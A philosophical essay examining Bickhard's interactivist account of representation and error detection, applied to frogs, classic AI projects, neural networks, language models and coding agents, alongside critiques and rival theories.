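A common objection to Bickhard's model is that it makes representation far too easy to have. Even a single-celled organism can meet the model's conditions for representation. Bielecka and Miłkowski, who sympathize with Bickhard's emphasis on error, say that simple tracking behavior, such as a bacterium's movement toward food, doesn't require representation.

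Bickhard accepts the description but denies that it is a problem. Under the subheading "Trivial is Good", he argues that if the simplest possible representation were complicated, evolution would probably never have produced it. A trivial version could appear by chance, and natural selection could then improve it. He concedes that in the simplest systems almost nothing depends on whether an indication was false. But it is easy to add a process that does, such as one that tries new strategies after a failure and changes nothing after a success.

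This is a good explanation of how representation could have started small, but it doesn't show that the small thing was already representation. Wings may have begun as stubs that were useless for flying, but that doesn't make the stubs wings. Bickhard thinks where we draw the line between the mental and the non-mental is arbitrary, since there is only a long series of gradual improvements. If he is right, whether to call the bacterium's states representations is partly a choice of words.

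It is harder to say whether the bacterium detects *errors* at all. It tumbles when the sugar begins to run out. We could say that it has registered the failure of its decision to swim, or equally that it has met a new condition and responded to it, as it always does. There is more reason to speak of error in the frog's case, because the frog has an indicated outcome that can fail to occur.

Even then, the frog learns little from its failure. Perhaps there was no fly, or the fly moved, or the frog's tongue was stiff from the cold. Bickhard acknowledges that a failure shows only that at least one of the presuppositions was false. He doesn't think the system needs to know which. It can vary what it does until something works, as evolution does, and any diagnosis it makes will be fallible.

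That explains how a creature could improve without a diagnosis, but it weakens the claim that the creature detects a false *representation*. Bielecka and Miłkowski point out that a control system can use feedback to revise its model of the world without being sensitive to what the model represents. They think sensitivity to content requires more, such as checking the model against several sources of feedback. Bickhard could reply that in his theory the content is only that this flick will work here, and a failed flick shows that to be false. This seems right, but it preserves the frog's ability to detect errors by attributing very little content to its representation. If the frog instead represented that there is a fly to its left, it couldn't tell from a missed flick whether that was false.

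There also seem to be errors that nobody could ever detect. Suppose the woman at the gate comes to believe that a cow stood in the field a hundred years ago today. Her belief is false, but there are no records or witnesses, and nothing she could do would turn out differently if it were true. If a system can only have representations whose falsity it could discover, it is hard to see how she could have this belief.

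Bickhard asks only that an agent be able to detect its errors "however fallibly and occasionally", which suggests that it needs to detect only some of them. If an agent can find out that she was wrong about cows in front of her, her belief about the past might get its content from the same abilities. That is plausible, and it is all that the argument from learning supports. The argument doesn't show that a creature unable to detect any of its errors has no representations. To show that, Bickhard needs his other argument, that nothing is true for a system unless it could be false for that system. Millikan would reject this for the same reason that she denies that thinkers must know what their thoughts are about.

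Other philosophers have kept error detection without making it a strict requirement. Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, combines correspondence with Bickhard's emphasis on action. He proposes that a mechanism represents something if it contains a part that resembles the thing's structure, guides action, can operate apart from the thing, and lets the system detect errors. He says these conditions are together sufficient but doesn't claim that each is necessary. So an animal could perhaps have an inner map that guides it around a forest and is wrong about a clearing the animal will never visit.

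Fodor, as Bielecka and Miłkowski read him, treated a creature's ability to detect an error as evidence that the relevant content belongs to its psychology. If a person spits out a pellet and looks again for the fly, we have good reason to think she was representing flies. We have no such reason in the frog's case, but that doesn't prove the frog isn't representing flies.

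## What the argument means for machines, from the 1995 book to current AI

At the end of the 1993 paper, Bickhard writes that the right kind of organization is "no more mysterious or impossible for machines" than for nervous systems. His example of a hungry frog supports this, since he describes the frog in terms of switches, which engineers can build. The system must be able to act on its surroundings and register that an action has failed.

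### What the 1993 paper rules out

A program that keeps a farm's records might store a string of bits for each cow. The bits stand for cows only to the programmer and the farmer. We can ask whether a frog represents something other than what the biologist has in mind, but Bickhard thinks this question hardly arises for the program, because if its symbols have no content for it, nothing else in it plausibly does.

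Neural networks looked more promising in 1993 because nobody writes down what their inner states stand for. Suppose engineers train one on photographs labeled "cow" or "horse". Training adjusts the connections between the network's units until cows produce one pattern of activity and horses another. Nobody designed these patterns, so content seems to have emerged from something that had none, which Bickhard says can't happen with encodings. He replies that only a correspondence has emerged. The network has learned to respond differently to two kinds of picture, but only the people who labeled the photographs know that its responses correspond to anything, or what they correspond to.

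Bickhard gives the same reply to Harnad, who hoped to ground symbols in analog copies of sensory input. An analog copy varies smoothly with its cause, as the height of mercury does with temperature. But a smooth correspondence gives the system no more access to the cause than any other correspondence does.

Bickhard concludes that "no passive system can have genuine representation", because a system that can't act has no possible actions to indicate. So if artificial intelligence aims to build things that know about the world, it must be "a branch of robotics, not of computer science or programming theory".

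The robot could be very simple. In *How to Build a Machine with Emergent Representational Content*, Bickhard derives content from "relatively simple principles of interactive system organization". In an endnote to the 1993 paper, he adds that a system pursuing a goal must also vary how it does so as its surroundings vary. A thermostat that can only turn on a furnace doesn't meet this condition, but one that chooses between a furnace and an air conditioner comes close.

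It isn't clear, though, whether the right switches are enough for a machine to have representations. The paper's discussion of machines mentions only how they control their activity. But its account of function ties success and failure to whether a process helps keep a system in existence, and a warm room doesn't keep a thermostat in existence. A robot that looked for its own charger would be a better candidate. Machines with representations probably existed in 1993 if switches are enough, but there may have been none if a machine also has to maintain itself.

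### The book with Loren Terveen

The 1993 paper cites the book as "in preparation", under the title *The Impasse of Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science*. It leaves a critique of SOAR and an explanation of why interaction needs real time for the book. SOAR is a problem-solving program whose creators hoped it would be a general architecture for intelligence. Bickhard calls it naive to claim that such systems had already captured representation.

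The mathematical theory of computation describes the order of a machine's steps but not how long they take. The order is enough for adding numbers, but a frog can do all the right steps in the right order and still miss the fly because its tongue arrives a second late. Programmers can add a clock to a computer, but Bickhard objects that the theory gives no reason for the clock, so adding one is ad hoc. He set the problem aside in 1993 and stayed within the ordinary theory of automata, so a digital computer with sensors and motors could run everything in his model from that year.

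Bickhard and Terveen (1995) begin *Foundational Issues in Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science* by asking how anyone could refute a whole research programme. If a program fails to understand stories, its designers can blame its small memory or missing facts, and the next program may do better, so repeated failures don't show that the approach is wrong. Similarly, an inventor can blame friction each time a perpetual motion machine fails, and it takes the laws of thermodynamics to show that the next one will fail too. Bickhard and Terveen intend the argument against encodingism to show, in the same way, that no program built on that approach can succeed.

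This is a fair point about failed programs. But if failures can't refute a research programme because the argument against it is one of principle, successes can't rescue it either. The argument has to stand without support from AI's record in the 1980s, however bad that record was.

Much of the book applies the argument to particular projects. SOAR could learn in the sense that it stored shortcuts when it solved a problem. But it built the shortcuts from symbols its designers had supplied, so it could at most rearrange the content it already had. In the CYC project, Douglas Lenat and his colleagues were entering common-sense knowledge by hand, hoping that enough of it would let a machine understand ordinary life. Bickhard and Terveen object that adding more sentences doesn't help if none of them mean anything to the machine.

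The survey also covers the frame problem, the difficulty of getting a program to work out what an event has and hasn't changed without checking every stored fact. The 1993 paper suggests why this might be easier for an interactive system. Someone far from home assumes that she could still get back to her living room, though it might take a plane, a taxi and a train. She doesn't have to update a list of facts about the room, because her assumption stands until something indicates otherwise. This idea is attractive, but a program can also treat its facts as unchanged by default. It is hard to tell which events should cancel which assumptions, and Bickhard's account has to solve that problem too.

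Rodney Brooks's robots are a more interesting case because they did act. Brooks built them from layers of simple behaviors, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, with no central model of the world, and he concluded that intelligence didn't need representation. Bickhard and Terveen think he was right to do without encodings but wrong to conclude that this ruled out representation. If a robot's sensors make one movement available rather than another, and the robot can detect that the movement failed, it meets the 1993 model's conditions for representation, even if its builder says it has none.

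The book also argues that learning requires errors that the learner can detect. In the early 1990s, people usually trained a network by supplying the right answer for each example. A training program compared the network's answer with the right one and adjusted the connections to reduce the difference. The network improved, but the comparison took place outside it. A system that learns by trial and error, as Bickhard thinks animals do, can learn without a teacher only if it can detect its own failures.

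### A language model and an agent

A large language model is a neural network that engineers first train to predict the next token of a text, usually a word or part of a word. Its states come to correspond to many things, including facts about cows, because people who knew about cows wrote some of the texts. For Bickhard, the model is a very good differentiator of texts, and its correspondences are of the kind he dismissed in 1993.

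Bickhard asks for predictions about the results of a system's own actions. A language model's prediction can be wrong, but it is about the next word in a text someone has already written, and that word stays the same whatever the model does. As in the early networks, the training program compares the prediction with the correct answer. When people later use the model, it usually gets no further information about which word was right.

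A conversation is less passive, because the model's words affect what the user types next. An agent, which consists of a language model and an ordinary program that carries out the commands the model writes, is far less passive. Suppose the programmer asks an agent to fix a bug in the farm's record program and then goes to bed. The agent reads some files, edits one and runs a set of tests. One test fails, and the error message becomes part of the model's input. The model tries a different edit, and the process continues until every test passes.

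This matches the 1993 model surprisingly well. Reading the files leaves the agent in a state that makes some edits more available than others. A switch keeps the activity going until a condition holds, and a failed strategy leads to a new one. The agent has no body, but Bickhard never explicitly requires one. He counts the rest of the body as part of the nervous system's environment, and he explains our grasp of numbers by letting one part of a mind interact with another. A computer's files could presumably be an environment too, so "robotics" would be too narrow a word for what his argument requires.

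### Whose error is it?

The failed test is arguably an error for the agent. The programmer is asleep, so nobody is interpreting the message. The failure occurs inside the loop and changes what the agent does next, which matches Bickhard's description of an error available to the system itself. It doesn't matter that the message is in English and a person chose the wording, as long as it leads the agent to try a different edit.

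Training can strengthen this case. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and engineers adjust it to make what it did in the successful attempts more likely. This resembles the trial-and-error learning that Bickhard sketched in 1993.

The opposing argument is that the programmer decided what counts as failure when she wrote the tests. If a test is wrong, the agent may "fail" by repairing the program correctly or "succeed" by putting the bug back. Nothing happens to the agent either way. A frog that keeps missing flies dies, whereas an agent that keeps failing tests keeps running until someone stops it or the budget runs out. So the standard seems to belong to the programmer, as the standard for a thermostat belongs to whoever wants the room warm.

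In 1993 Bickhard defined a process as functional if it made a pattern more likely to exist in future, "either the same instance or new instances". A defender of the agent could argue that it meets this definition, because an agent that fixes bugs attracts customers, and its makers then run more copies of it. But good hammers also lead people to make more hammers, and Bickhard says the functions of tools depend on the people who use them.

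Depending on people's wishes can't be what disqualifies the agent from having representations of its own. Dairy cows exist because farmers want milk, and nobody thinks that a cow's perceptions therefore belong to the farmer. The difference is that a cow also keeps itself going from minute to minute, by breathing, eating and avoiding wolves, and it can do these things badly. Today's agents do very little of this, since their power stays on whether or not the tests pass.

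The answer depends on the ambiguity in the 1993 paper. If the right switches are enough for representation, a failed test can be an error for the agent, and current agents have modest representations of what will happen if they make a given edit. If a system must also maintain itself, the failure is an error only for its trainers and users. The second reading fits the rest of the paper better, because Bickhard introduced self-maintenance so that success and failure wouldn't depend on an observer. If he dropped that requirement for machines, their success and failure would depend on an observer again.

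Experiments can test the separate question of whether models notice their mistakes at all. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Ken Tsui put the same errors either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The tasks ranged from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics problems. The 14 models he tested were far worse at correcting an error in their own answer than the same error in a user's message, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

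"Wait" contains no information about what went wrong, so the models must already have been able to find the errors, but nothing prompted them to look. Bickhard's test requires an error that can change what the system does next, and these models seem to have needed only that one word to meet it. Tsui suggests that the cause is the training data, because the example answers people write rarely include a mistake followed by a correction. By contrast, he says, models trained with reinforcement learning can learn to correct themselves from the outcomes of their attempts. That supports Bickhard and Terveen's claim about learning. It doesn't settle whether these were errors for the models themselves or only for Tsui, who had to decide which answers were right.

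### A defense of content in language models

*The Vector Grounding Problem*, by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, describes a way for language models to have content that doesn't depend on Bickhard's conditions. They apply the historical theory of function to these models. After the first stage of training, engineers often adjust a model using people's ratings of its answers, and the raters tend to prefer true answers. If a state inside the model survived this process because it carried information about cows, it has the function of carrying that information, and it can misrepresent cows when it goes wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of content.

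Bickhard would agree that a body isn't sufficient, since a robot full of sensors might have only correspondences. He would reject the rest because a history of selection makes no difference to what the system does now, which is also why he rejects Millikan's account of the frog. Anyone who found Millikan's replies convincing will probably think that some language models have content. The arguments about frogs apply to language models almost unchanged, except that a model's history is recent and engineers can look it up.

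### Bickhard as an ally against computationalism

Other philosophers use Bickhard to support a more pessimistic view of computers than his own. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, argue that computation can't produce consciousness, because a computation is only a description that somebody applies to a physical process. They compare it to a map, since even a weather model that predicts a storm perfectly doesn't produce rain.

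Bickhard and Terveen don't think that putting the computer in a robot would give its symbols content. A robot's sensors turn light or heat into voltages, and a converter that an engineer calibrated turns the voltages into numbers. The program works only on the numbers, and motors turn its results into movement. Searle gave a similar answer in 1980 to the suggestion that his Chinese Room would understand Chinese if it controlled a robot. He said the robot's camera would only give the man inside more symbols, and the man would go on following rules.

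This is a good reply to anyone who thinks symbols get their meaning from being wired to a camera, and Bickhard agrees with it. But his robot's content is supposed to come from indications of what the robot could do, not from the wiring between sensors and symbols. Searle could answer that the man might follow rules for those indications too, such as "after squiggle, make S120 available", without knowing that he was controlling a robot. Bickhard's best response is that the representations would belong to the robot, not the man, just as the frog's don't belong to any one of its nerve cells.

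The argument that a robot receives only numbers also has a difficulty, because the brain doesn't receive light either, only nerve impulses that the eye produces in response to light. If working on converted signals cuts a robot off from the world, it should cut us off as well. So Bishop and Nasuto's case has to rest on their other claim, that a brain's activity matters to the organism because of metabolism, while a computer's states have no significance of their own.

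They cite Bickhard in support of this. Defenders of computationalism such as Miłkowski say that computation is a real property of certain mechanisms, not just a description of them. Bishop and Nasuto reply that someone still has to choose where the system begins and ends and which of its physical states count as the same. Even if the mechanism is real, they say, its states don't gain the kind of significance Bickhard tried to explain, where things can go well or badly for the system itself. The agent that worked through the night shows why the system's boundary is a matter of choice. We could count the language model as the system, or the model and the program that runs its commands, or both plus the tests. An animal's efforts to stay alive give it a boundary that doesn't depend on our choice.

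But the 1993 paper doesn't support their main premise. Bickhard mentions the claim that anything can count as a universal computer under the right description, but says "I'm not convinced that the issue is that wide open" and points out that descriptions can be false. He even uses the organization of a computer as an example of how new properties really emerge when parts are put together. So he agrees with Bishop and Nasuto that computation alone doesn't make anything matter to a system, but he doesn't think that computation exists only for observers.

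Bishop and Nasuto also write about a different topic, consciousness, which the 1993 paper leaves for other work. They think an artificial system might be conscious if it had the right physical organization, which is similar in form to what Bickhard says about content.

### The forecast of "ultimate failure"

According to the publisher's description of Bickhard and Terveen's book, research based on encodingism is doomed to distortion and "ultimate failure". By late 2026, AI systems could often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for generations. These systems had trained networks at their core, which Bickhard had classed as differentiators without content, so the forecast was wrong if it was about what such machines would be able to do.

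The 1993 paper makes the narrower claim that attempts to build machines "with genuine representational content" will fail as long as they stay within the old framework. A theorem doesn't refute that, any more than a calculator's correct answer shows that it is thinking about numbers. Bickhard even allowed that training networks to sort their inputs might be "of fundamental importance for some purposes".

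Separating the two claims saves the argument but makes content look less important. Bickhard wanted content to make a difference to what a system does, and he objected to historical functions because they make no such difference. If a machine without content can prove a hard theorem and repair a large program, readers may reasonably ask what content would add.

Bickhard could answer instead that the best systems of 2026 are no longer passive. They act, fail and try again, and engineers train them on the results, so perhaps they succeed because they have become more like the machines he described. Learning from outcomes has clearly helped, but models trained mainly to predict text could already write essays and working programs. If every failure in AI counts against encodings and every success counts in favor of interaction, the record can't test either theory.

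A fairer test would compare two similar systems, one that could act and learn from its own failures and one that learned only from records of what others had done. If the first did much better, Bickhard and Terveen would have been right about how to build capable machines. Even then, a defender of Millikan's theory could say that both systems had content, and Bishop and Nasuto could say that neither was conscious.
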